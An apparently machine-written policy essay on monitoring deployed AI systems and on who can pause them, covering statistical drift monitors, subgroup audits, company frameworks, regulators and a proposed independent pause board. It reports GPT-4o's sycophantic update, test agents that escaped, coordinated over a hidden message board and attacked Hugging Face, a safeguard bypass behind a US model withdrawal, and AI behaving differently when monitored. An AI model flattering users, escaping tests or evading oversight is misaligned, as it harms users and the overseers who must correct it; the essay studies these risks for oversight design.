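Some changes in the data are harmless, and an alarm that goes off for every change soon loses people's attention. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor designed to ignore mild changes in the people using a system. It works with AI models that predict a number or category whose true value later becomes known. The monitor ranks each new prediction error among earlier errors. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The method calculates the winnings from bets that the ranks will be unusually high or low, and these winnings form an e-process called a conformal test martingale.

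WATCH extends this standard method by giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new users, so that a change in the mix of users does not by itself look like a failure. It also adds a second monitor that tracks only the inputs. If both monitors detect a change, the users have probably changed too much for the model to work well. If only the main monitor does, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

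In one experiment, the researchers used data from a US survey of medical spending and made a harmless change to the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 new cases. In the average over 200 runs, the standard method raised an unnecessary alarm and WATCH did not. The researchers then introduced harmful changes in three datasets and measured the average number of cases before an alarm. All the methods had a false-alarm limit of 1%.

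| Data | WATCH | Standard martingale | Tracking the error rate directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

WATCH and the standard martingale both detected changes three to five times as fast as tracking the error rate did, so WATCH's advantage over the martingale is fewer needless alarms. The experiments used fairly small neural networks, artificial changes and labels that arrived promptly, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would work on a chatbot.

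Prinster and colleagues also had to correct their theory. Earlier versions of the paper left out an assumption about how new data may depend on old data, and the researchers later found a counterexample with only three observations. They report that the correction does not affect their experiments.

For systems that run for a long time, WATCH offers a weaker guarantee that limits how often false alarms occur. In the experiments, at least 20,000 cases would pass on average before a false alarm. This guarantee may suit a frequently updated system better than a single 5% limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm.

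### The alarms that kept firing

Ville's inequality limits false alarms only if the data meet the test's assumptions. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, checked this by running a conformal test martingale on a system that corrects forecasts as new data arrive. They used five streams of real data, including weather, traffic and electricity use, with three forecasting models and three versions of the monitoring set-up. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 135 runs. If nothing had changed, a 5% limit would allow false alarms in about 7 runs. All 135 produced alarms, and some produced more than 1,000.

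Real weather and traffic change, so some of the alarms may have been justified. To check whether the software was at fault, Han and Qu ran the monitor on random data that met its assumptions, and at most 1 run in 60 produced an alarm. They then ran the whole forecasting system on artificial data in which nothing changed, and all 60 runs produced alarms. The system continually adjusted itself, and those adjustments helped produce the errors used by the monitor. In the real streams, neighbouring forecasts also covered almost the same period, so one unusual hour could affect many errors in a row.

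The system's automatic response to the alarms caused the damage. After each alarm, it adjusted faster to new data and reset its estimate of its own uncertainty, as if conditions had changed. During a disturbance in the weather data, new alarms every 5 to 10 steps kept it in this state. At the worst moment, its error with one forecasting model was 12 times as large as without the monitor. With the other two models, the errors grew so large that all six runs had to end early.

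Further tests traced these breakdowns to the reset combined with the unrealistic assumption that the system receives the true values immediately. When the values arrived 96 steps late, no run broke down, but the errors were still larger than without the monitor. A simple rule that limited the influence of extreme readings greatly reduced the damage from isolated bad readings in most of the data, although it came with no guarantee about false alarms.

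Han and Qu tested only one configuration, so their results do not show that such monitors usually fail. But a company could easily repeat their check by running its monitor on a system it knows is unchanged and counting the alarms. It should also choose a response that does little damage if an alarm is false. Returning users to a chatbot's previous version would often qualify, but automatically retraining the chatbot would not. The CAST board was similarly cautious when it checked its data before advising that the trial be stopped.

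### Harm in small groups

An acceptable overall rate of harm can hide a high rate in a small group of users. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's conversations are with teenagers in crisis, and the rate of harm among them is 20 in 10,000. If the rate among everyone else is 0.8 in 10,000, the overall rate is 0.99 in 10,000, which is just within the limit, and the alarm will probably never go off.

The company could run a separate test for each group. With a Bonferroni correction for 100 groups, each test's threshold would rise from 20 to 2,000. Detecting a doubled rate would then take about 200,000 conversations in the affected group alone. The company would also have to think of the right groups in advance.

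An auditor can instead search for weak spots, using each result to decide what to test next and when to stop. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents tests that remain valid under this kind of search. The tests use two opposing hypotheses. The first is that the system performs acceptably in every group above a certain size, which was 5% of cases in the paper's experiments. The second is that the auditor's search will find a group in which it doesn't. Rejecting the first hypothesis means that the auditor has found a failure, while rejecting the second means only that the system has passed this audit.

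The researchers simulated an AI system that was worse at chemistry than at other sciences, using questions from GPQA, a difficult science benchmark. Auditors that learned from earlier answers found the weakness much more often than those that followed a fixed plan. The fixed-plan auditors often passed the faulty system because they had looked in the wrong places. An auditor that already knew about the weakness could confirm it with as few as 15 to 25 questions.

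Zhou and colleagues also audited an AI system that extracts information about patients' housing, drug use and other circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. When the standard was set at 83% agreement, their adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the worst categories without knowing which category each case belonged to.

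Small audits worked here because the failures were common. Testing the category with 58% agreement against the 83% standard would take about 20 cases on average. Serious harm that occurs in 1 conversation per 10,000 would rarely appear in a sample that small, unless the auditor could provoke it deliberately. Passing an audit also takes longer than failing one. The researchers prove that no valid test can usefully conclude that a search has failed before the auditor has used up the agreed search budget.

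### What zero events can show

For the rarest harms, the company may have no events to count. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit for p of approximately:

3/n

Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three, and it gives the same limit as the earlier example of 1,100 patients without liver damage. The company would need about three million conversations with no such harm to rule out a rate above one in a million with 95% confidence. At a million conversations a day, a rate of one in a million would still mean one case a day.

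*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to small groups. If teenagers in crisis account for 1% of conversations, three million conversations with no harm found include just 30,000 with these teenagers, so they rule out only a harm rate above 1 in 10,000 in that group.

A "clean" record also requires that someone would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before the readers rely on a count of zero. If the company detects only half of all cases, it needs six million conversations instead of three million for the same assurance.

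Several conversations with the same person also provide less evidence than the same number with different people. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*, in which each child had received several treatments, calculated the limit for different degrees of similarity between the outcomes of one child's treatments. In the extreme case, each user's conversations are either all harmful or all safe, so three million conversations with 300,000 people count as only 300,000 observations, and the limit becomes 1 in 100,000.

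Waiting to count harmful events is no use when a single event might kill thousands of people. Monitors can still look for warning signs, such as users who nearly succeed in getting dangerous instructions. But the link between those signs and a catastrophe is uncertain, and ordinary use reveals little about what a determined attacker could do.

### Monitoring clinical AI

Medicine has some of the most detailed proposals for monitoring AI after release, but practice lags behind. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They recommend testing first whether the data have changed, then whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance set in advance. If it has, the next step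 is to find out which patients are affected. Their proposal covers only models that predict things such as a patient's risk of disease, not chatbots.

A medical AI system can also look less accurate because it helps patients. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When doctors respond to a warning by treating the patient early and the patient recovers, the warning looks like a mistake. A model retrained on such cases may learn that high-risk patients are safe. Counting deaths after deployment does not solve this problem without a control group.

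Fosset and colleagues propose rules for moving from monitoring to a trial. If the model's risk estimates drift slightly without affecting patients, monitoring continues. If patients may be affected, the hospital pauses the model for the group at risk and may run a randomised trial, such as one in which sites start using the corrected model at different times. After a major failure, the model stays off until a full trial shows that it helps patients. In one illustration, the hospital turns off sepsis warnings for patients aged 70 and over, adjusts the model, and runs it for a week without showing doctors the results before turning the warnings back on. The team in charge is less independent than a monitoring board because, alongside statisticians and a patient or community representative, it includes an engineer responsible for updating the model.

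*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) proposes letting the AI keep changing during a trial. In a "dynamic deployment", researchers evaluate the whole system, including its users, its interface and the way it learns from feedback. They measure outcomes such as how many patients return to hospital within 30 days. These trials can have a control group but don't need one.

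Rosenthal and colleagues point to early drug trials that adjust each new patient's dose based on earlier results. These trials support changing a trial as data arrive, but the drug in them stays the same. A dynamic deployment shows how well an AI system works under a particular method of updating it, but it may reveal little about how well the latest version works. Without a control group, it also cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes at the hospital. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that the risks of continual learning may outweigh its benefits for surgical robots and for systems that act without human supervision.

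## Who can pause an AI system now

A statistical alarm protects users only if someone can act on it. In a clinical trial, the monitoring board advises on whether to stop, the sponsor decides, and a regulator can intervene. AI developers make most decisions about pausing their systems themselves, but a few other bodies can now delay a model's release or have it withdrawn.

### How OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update

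The developer can act fastest because it runs the system. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. On May 2, OpenAI published an account of what had gone wrong.

The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI concluded that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

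The tests before release had looked good. In a randomised comparison, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no formal test measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had only those impressions to weigh against the favourable test results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the faulty version for about four days.

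The comparison had a control group, but it measured whether users liked the answers, which is close to what the new reward had trained the model to achieve. An independent board would have seen the same numbers and might have made the same mistake. But it would have had less reason to want the release, and could have asked for a test of what was bothering the experts. OpenAI said that in future it would let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even if the evidence was not numerical.

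### Company safety frameworks

Several developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards or a halt. They are the closest thing in AI to a stopping boundary. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. If a model reaches the "critical" level in one of these areas, OpenAI is supposed to stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal group assesses the model, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

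OpenAI's framework defines its levels in words. In cybersecurity, for example, a model at the critical level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. People can disagree about whether a model has reached that level, but not about whether Z has reached 2.96. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, whereas a drug trial's stopping boundary does not change when another company takes fewer precautions.

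The cybersecurity threshold did lead OpenAI to pause some training and testing in August 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by two advocacy groups that campaign for stronger oversight of the company. OpenAI had found that its next model, Astra, might have reached the critical level. On August 18 it promised new safeguards and a revised framework, and ten days later it restarted its largest training run. When the review came out in September, OpenAI had classed Astra as critical but had not yet revised the framework.

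OpenAI deserves some credit for slowing down. But it had not written down in advance what would allow it to resume, so it had to design the safeguards while a valuable model was delayed until they were ready. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the company had divided that team's work among other teams in July and has not said who ordered the slowdown.

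California's SB 53 now exposes developers to penalties if they break the frameworks they publish under it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document to comply with this law and EU rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new document leaves out the commitment to stop development at the critical level and mostly covers models released outside the company. Penalties for breaking promises make those promises more credible, but they also give companies a reason to promise less.

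### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the AI body that most resembles a monitoring board. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In 2024 OpenAI said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee, with the full board, could delay a release until its concerns were addressed. OpenAI restructured in October 2025 under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under those agreements, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release.

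The chair is Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members named in 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) still described a panel of four. Paul Christiano, a government adviser on AI safety who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined in September 2026.

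Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano would be a director of both the company and the nonprofit, but the OpenAI Foundation says that Christiano will only be a non-voting observer on the company's board. The difference matters because, before this appointment, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board and so oversaw a company they helped to run. Under the agreements, the company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. This legal duty is useful, but the FDA's approach to monitoring boards is to keep people with such conflicts off them.

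In May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that the company had not resisted. He said the committee's requests for information had also delayed models on many other occasions. OpenAI has not said which models these were or what worried the committee, so outsiders can't tell whether the delays prevented any harm.

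*Not For Private Gain* gives two reasons to doubt that OpenAI's committee can supervise the company closely: its members work part-time, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. A monitoring board's members are also part-time, but an independent statistician prepares their reports, whereas the committee depends largely on what company leaders tell it.

Its best-known power also concerns releases, but a model can do damage before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

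Warnings preceded the attack. The agents began using an improvised message board on May 12, and some staff noticed it that month but did not understand its significance. On June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company resumed testing three days later. OpenAI learned that its models were behind the attack about a week after it happened, when Hugging Face had already reported it to the police.

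A body with the power to stop internal tests might have prevented this if someone had told it about the earlier incidents, but a veto over releases could not have. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about them.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that can elect and remove some of the company's directors through a special class of shares. Anthropic says the trust began with five trustees, who have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security and are meant to have no financial interest in the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the number of directors the trust could elect was to rise in stages from one of five to three.

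Trust appointees have since become a majority of Anthropic's board, with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic noted in its announcement that he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, which arguably makes the trustees more independent than most monitoring boards, whose members the sponsor usually picks.

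But according to a later announcement by Anthropic, the trust's job is to select directors and advise the company. None of these descriptions gives the trustees a role in reviewing models before release or in reviewing data on harm afterwards. If they thought a model was dangerous, they could urge the directors to withdraw it and, if that failed, replace the directors they had elected. That could take weeks, and the trustees would first have to learn of the danger. The trust may still influence releases by choosing cautious directors, but this would be hard to detect from outside. There seems to be no public case of the trust stopping a release.

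### The European Commission

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers' duties for new models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on August 2, 2026. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

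The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, who may get access to the source code. A scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI developers, can alert the Commission to a risk. Like a monitoring board, the panel only advises, but it doesn't routinely receive results from each developer.

The European Commission's legal grounds for acting are public but broad. It can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a Europe-wide danger. It can restrict or withdraw a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". Before making a request, it may hold a formal dialogue with the developer, which is fair to the company but could be slow in an emergency. There seems to be no published case of the Commission withdrawing a model.

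### The US withdrawal of June 2026

The US government has no general law for withdrawing AI models, but on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the ban as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

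The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to an Anthropic statement published by MLex (2026). Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It restored Fable 5 gradually from July 1. Mythos 5 was at first cleared only for US organisations. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had spent the intervening weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Other developers cannot tell from this what standard they have to meet.

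OpenAI had a similar experience that month. Under government pressure, it initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying this should not become "the long-term default".

The US system is formally voluntary. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing advanced models and, as Just Security points out, created no licensing requirement. Just Security expected courts to block any licensing requirement imposed without a basis in law. But courts can do that only if a company sues, and both companies cooperated with the government instead.

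The government reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It is still unclear which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approach "opaque, almost vibes-based" (quoted by PYMNTS).

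The company in the imagined pneumonia trial knew before enrolling anyone that the halfway threshold was a Z of 2.96. After the meeting, anyone with the data could check whether the board had followed its plan. Nobody outside the government can check the June decision this way. Other developers don't know whether the same flaw in their models would lead to a ban, and the public can't tell whether the government treats companies alike.

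The government has some reason for secrecy, because describing a way around safeguards could help attackers. It also needs room for judgement, as monitoring boards do. But it could publish its criteria without revealing the flaw. When the FDA suspends a drug trial, it acts on grounds set out in its regulations and must send the sponsor a written explanation within 30 days. The sponsor then knows what it has to fix, and may keep the details confidential.

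### Comparing the four bodies

| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust | European Commission | US Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members or leaders | The Foundation's board | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | EU governments and the European Parliament | The president, with Senate approval |
| What it sees | Leaders' briefings and any data it requests | No regular safety data mentioned | Documents and model access on demand | Not public, but an outside report in June 2026 |
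| What triggers action | Unresolved safety concerns | The trustees' judgement of the directors | Broad grounds set out in law | Unpublished criteria |
| Does its decision bind the company? | Yes, by agreement | Only on who sits on the board | Yes, with fines for refusing | Yes, under export law |
| Has it used its power? | Two formal delays | To appoint directors | No published case | Yes, for nearly three weeks |

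All four have more formal power than a monitoring board, but they don't see the evidence regularly, as a board does. None is known to receive scheduled reports, prepared by someone independent of the developer, that compare harm under a new model with harm under the old one. The Commerce Department acted on a finding that happened to reach it. OpenAI's committee could have very good information, but only if company leaders pass it on or the members know what to ask for.

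### Who may speak to outside evaluators

Outside evaluators could supply some of this evidence, but they depend on the developer for access and on its staff for explanations. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to investigate. OpenAI's technical contact for METR was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. METR published a detailed report in late August. On October 1, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues: Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack, and Jasmine Wang, a manager on the safety team.

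OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

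The three researchers dispute this, and their accounts differ from one another:

- Korbak reported being told, though not in writing, that the reason was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote.
- Wang said the company's stated reason was access to an executive's email. According to Wang, OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting, and the IT department had not acted on a request to remove it.
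- Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Their joint letter says that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

In the letter, published on October 8, they also denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

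The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, particularly about security flaws, and an employee can care about safety and still break a reasonable rule. Wang's case, as Wang describes it, may have nothing to do with METR. But when a company dismisses the employee who was its main contact with an investigator and gives only a general reason, it will make other employees wary of talking to investigators, whether or not it intends to.

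Clinical trials reduce this problem by having an independent statistician, rather than the sponsor's staff, report to the board. METR had no such person and needed people inside OpenAI to explain the company's systems. A written agreement on what Korbak could share would not have removed that dependence, but either side could have used it to show whether Korbak had broken a rule.

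## Drafting a staged AI release with an independent power to pause

An AI developer could give one independent board both regular evidence of harm and the authority to act on it. There seems to be no detailed proposal for such a board. The closest is a passage in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a guide for developers whose released models turn out to be dangerous. It suggests that they could learn from how drug trials pause after a patient is harmed. The board investigates, then recommends restarting the trial, keeping it stopped, or restarting slowly with more testing. This description overstates how much boards investigate accidents, since they mostly compare groups of patients. But a slow restart with more testing would suit AI well.

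Several published proposals supply other parts of the design.

### Approval, auditing and incident reports

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends regulating general-purpose models somewhat as the FDA regulates the riskiest medical devices. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts for the report. Under the proposal, developers would have to show a regulator that a model was safe before selling it, and outside auditors would check the evidence. After release, the law could force developers, and the websites that host their models, to restrict, suspend or retire a model that caused harm.

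The institute acknowledges that this would be expensive, which could favour large companies, and that regulators might depend on the industry for expertise. The FDA also mostly tests devices for a narrow purpose, which a chatbot doesn't have. A chatbot that gives safe medical advice may still help someone make a weapon.

The Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter compares AI with drugs in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a preliminary draft that preceded a paper with Carson Ezell. He defines approval regulation as compulsory experiments combined with a veto based on their results. It works for drugs because each drug is a particular molecule from a known company, and regulators know which harms to look for, such as liver damage. An AI model is harder to define, many people might one day build one unobserved, and nobody can put reliable probabilities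 on some of the harms.

Carpenter does not reject the idea. Approval is more feasible when there are few producers, and governments could try parts of it and reverse any that failed. Drug companies also have a strong reason to behave well, because they earn more from newer drugs than from older ones and need the regulator to keep approving new ones. AI developers release new models so often that a veto would probably give them a similar reason to behave well.

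An approval decision rests on evidence from before the release, whereas a monitoring board reviews evidence as it arrives. Auditing is closer to the board's work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety claims. It defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends that the leading developers reach the second soon. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Because a finding may become misleading within days or weeks, the paper also recommends that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

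Auditors can warn, but they usually can't stop anything. They also need to hear about harm that appears only after release. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a government system for reporting harmful events, similar to the systems for drugs and aircraft. Companies would have to report the severe events on a short list, and anyone could voluntarily report lesser ones. A broader duty to report might produce so many poor reports that important ones get missed.

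Such reports could reveal harms that nobody had thought to look for, but the company would still need a control group to tell whether a new version is more dangerous.

### A plan in four stages

The following plan is an example for the imagined chatbot that handles a million conversations a day. Its numbers are illustrations, not recommendations. The chatbot's old version causes serious harm in about 1 conversation in 10,000.

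| | Internal use | Vetted users | Random 1% of traffic | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 2,000 employees for two weeks | 5,000 people who have agreed to take part, for three weeks | 10,000 conversations a day for four weeks, plus 10,000 on the old version | 10%, 50% and then 99% of traffic, a week apart |
| Outcomes watched | Attempts to evade restrictions or hide actions | The same, plus ways around the safeguards and serious harm | Serious harm under each version | The same, plus reports from people who don't use the chatbot |
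| Pause threshold | One confirmed attempt | One repeatable way to get dangerous instructions, or strong evidence of harm above 1 in 10,000 | Evidence of 20 to 1 that the new version is twice as harmful | The same, or one confirmed event from a published list of disasters and near misses |
| Evidence needed to advance | An explanation for every incident, and outside tests of dangerous abilities | Repairs that outside testers have failed to break | A 95% confidence interval that rules out a doubling of harm | To end extra monitoring, an interval that rules out a 40% increase |
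| Who decides to advance | Company and board | Company and board | Company and board | Company and board |

The company and the board can each pause the release on their own at any stage, but both must agree before it moves forward. This gives the board more power than a trial's monitoring board has. In a drug trial, though, a regulator can suspend the trial if the sponsor ignores good advice, and most AI developers face no equivalent regulator.

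Internal use comes first because AI agents can do damage before they reach customers. Anthropic's releases in June 2026 offer a precedent for the second stage, a limited release. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies. The public got the same model under the name Claude Fable 5, with filters that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Specialists are good at finding flaws, but a low rate of harm among them is weak evidence that a model is safe for teenagers in distress.

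In the third stage, a classifier flags suspicious conversations from both groups, and reviewers judge them without knowing which version produced them. If the classifier flags 1 conversation in 100, the reviewers have 200 a day to read. If the rate of harm doubled, the alarm would go off after 18 days on average, and within the four weeks about 80% of the time. If the classifier missed half the harms, detection would take twice as long.

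Passing this stage is harder than avoiding the alarm. If each group had 28 serious harms in four weeks, the new version's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.7 times the old version's, so it would pass. But about a quarter of new versions that are just as safe as the old one would fail by chance. Running the stage for six weeks would cut that to about one in ten.

The two limits resemble those in the LIGHT trial, which had to rule out a doubling of risk before approval and a 40% increase afterwards. To test the second limit, 1% of users would stay on the old version during the general release. If the versions were equally safe, the test would take about five weeks.

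Setting these numbers in advance avoids a common weakness in company promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's framework for committing to "pause development when necessary" without specifying what would trigger a pause.

### A charter for the board

The company and the board would agree on a charter before the first stage. An invented one might read:

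1. **Appointment.** A government regulator appoints five members for a single three-year term: a statistician, a security specialist, an AI researcher, a doctor or psychologist, and someone to represent people who don't use the chatbot. Members own no shares in AI developers and don't work for one for two years before or after serving. The company pays into a fund, and the fund pays the members.
2. **Data access.** The board's own statistician takes records directly from the company's systems, without users' names, and compares the versions every week. The board receives all internal incident reports within 24 hours and may interview staff in private.
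3. **Emergency meetings.** One member is always on call and can pause a release for 72 hours. Any employee can ask for this. The full board meets within that time, and three votes can extend the pause to 30 days.
4. **Default.** If an alarm goes off and nobody on the board answers within an hour, the previous version returns automatically. If the board doesn't answer a request to advance within a week, the release stays at its current stage and the regulator appoints substitutes.
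5. **Public notice.** Within 24 hours of a pause, the board publishes what it has paused and the general reason. It can withhold details that would help attackers for up to 90 days.
6. **Ending a pause.** The company explains in writing what went wrong, what it changed and how it tested the change. The board replies within a week, with reasons. A pause lapses after 30 days unless three members renew it in writing. However it ends, the release restarts one stage back. The company can appeal to the regulator, but the pause continues in the meantime.

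Brundage and colleagues recommend similar gaps between working for auditors and working for developers, and that auditors depend less on payment by the company they review. The first clause still requires a suitable regulator, which the United States lacks. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with a step one company can take alone, which is to publish who has the authority to stop its systems. A contract could then give that authority to an outsider, and a law could later make it permanent. A contract would be quicker than a law, but the company could decline to renew the contract if it disliked the board.

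Unlike a drug sponsor, the company would see all the data on harm, because its engineers need the data to fix faults. The board's separate statistician is therefore more important than in a drug trial, since the company will also have opinions about which harms count.

The rule that any employee can ask for a pause comes from *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which makes recommendations for a single large project to build highly capable AI. It lets any worried employee trigger a first halt and requires more senior approval for longer ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", so the board should also practise using its power. A drill every few months would show whether the company can restore the old version within an hour.

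Existing rules are weakest on how a pause ends. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other instruments for governing AI and found seven with binding requirements to stop a system. None fully specified when the system could run again. In 2026, during the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI rebuilt the service that its agents were misusing and wiped their message board. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the agents built a new message board within days of the tests restarting. A monitoring board that had asked for a written explanation before the restart might have noticed that nobody yet understood what the agents were doing.

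### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

People in a drug trial agree to take part, and the drug mostly affects them, whereas a chatbot can harm people who have never used it, for instance by helping someone defraud them. The company can tell users about the random stage and let them opt out, and the board can collect reports from the public. To detect harm that spreads between people, the company could give the new version to whole cities and compare them with others, though this would require far more data. But the company can't ask permission from everyone a chatbot might harm, so consent cannot justify the risk as it does in a trial. Only a public authority can plausibly accept such a risk on other people's behalf, which is another reason for a regulator to appoint the board.

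The design does not work for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, because anyone who has downloaded them can run the model indefinitely. A board could stop further downloads from the main websites, but it could not recall existing copies. It would have to treat publishing the weights as a separate, irreversible decision and make it before the release. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends a supermajority for decisions of this kind, which might mean four votes on a board of five.

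A drug can't hurt patients until someone takes it, but an AI agent can break into another company's computers while it is still being tested. Extending the board's authority to internal use deals with part of this problem. The statistical stopping rules from drug trials don't carry over, because there is no control group and even one incident may be unacceptable. The board would have to rely on warning signs and on staff who report them. It could also ask to approve large training runs, but it would then be judging a model that doesn't exist yet.

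Frequent updates would make this design harder to run. A company that updated its chatbot 50 times a year, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, could expect two or three needless pauses a year. Raising the threshold from 20 to 100 would reduce this to at most one every two years on average, but the average time to detect a doubled rate of harm would rise from 18 to 27 days. With weekly updates and a four-week stage, the company would also be testing four versions at once. If each built on the last, a fault in the first would probably be in all of them. Combining small updates into a monthly release would be simpler. Urgent fixes that only add restrictions could skip the stages.

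A board that meets every few months can't respond within hours, and after a general release, a doubled rate of harm would mean about four more serious harms every hour. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading automatically when prices fall to a level fixed in advance. An AI system could likewise return to the old version automatically when the rate of harm reached a set level, and the board would then decide whether to confirm the return. This works well for a chatbot that answers questions, but it is riskier for an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records, because an abrupt stop could leave them unusable. The company would need to work out in advance how each kind of task can end safely. Perez adds that stopping an agent in one place may leave its activity running elsewhere.

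A system may also behave differently when it detects monitoring, so good results under close monitoring are weaker evidence than they would be for a drug.

Finally, competitors may not pause when the company does. This matters little for an ordinary fault, because the company's customers still have the old version. It matters much more if the danger comes from how fast the whole industry is developing more capable models. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, each company can slow its own work but not that of the others. A board attached to one developer can't address that danger; only rules that bind all developers could.

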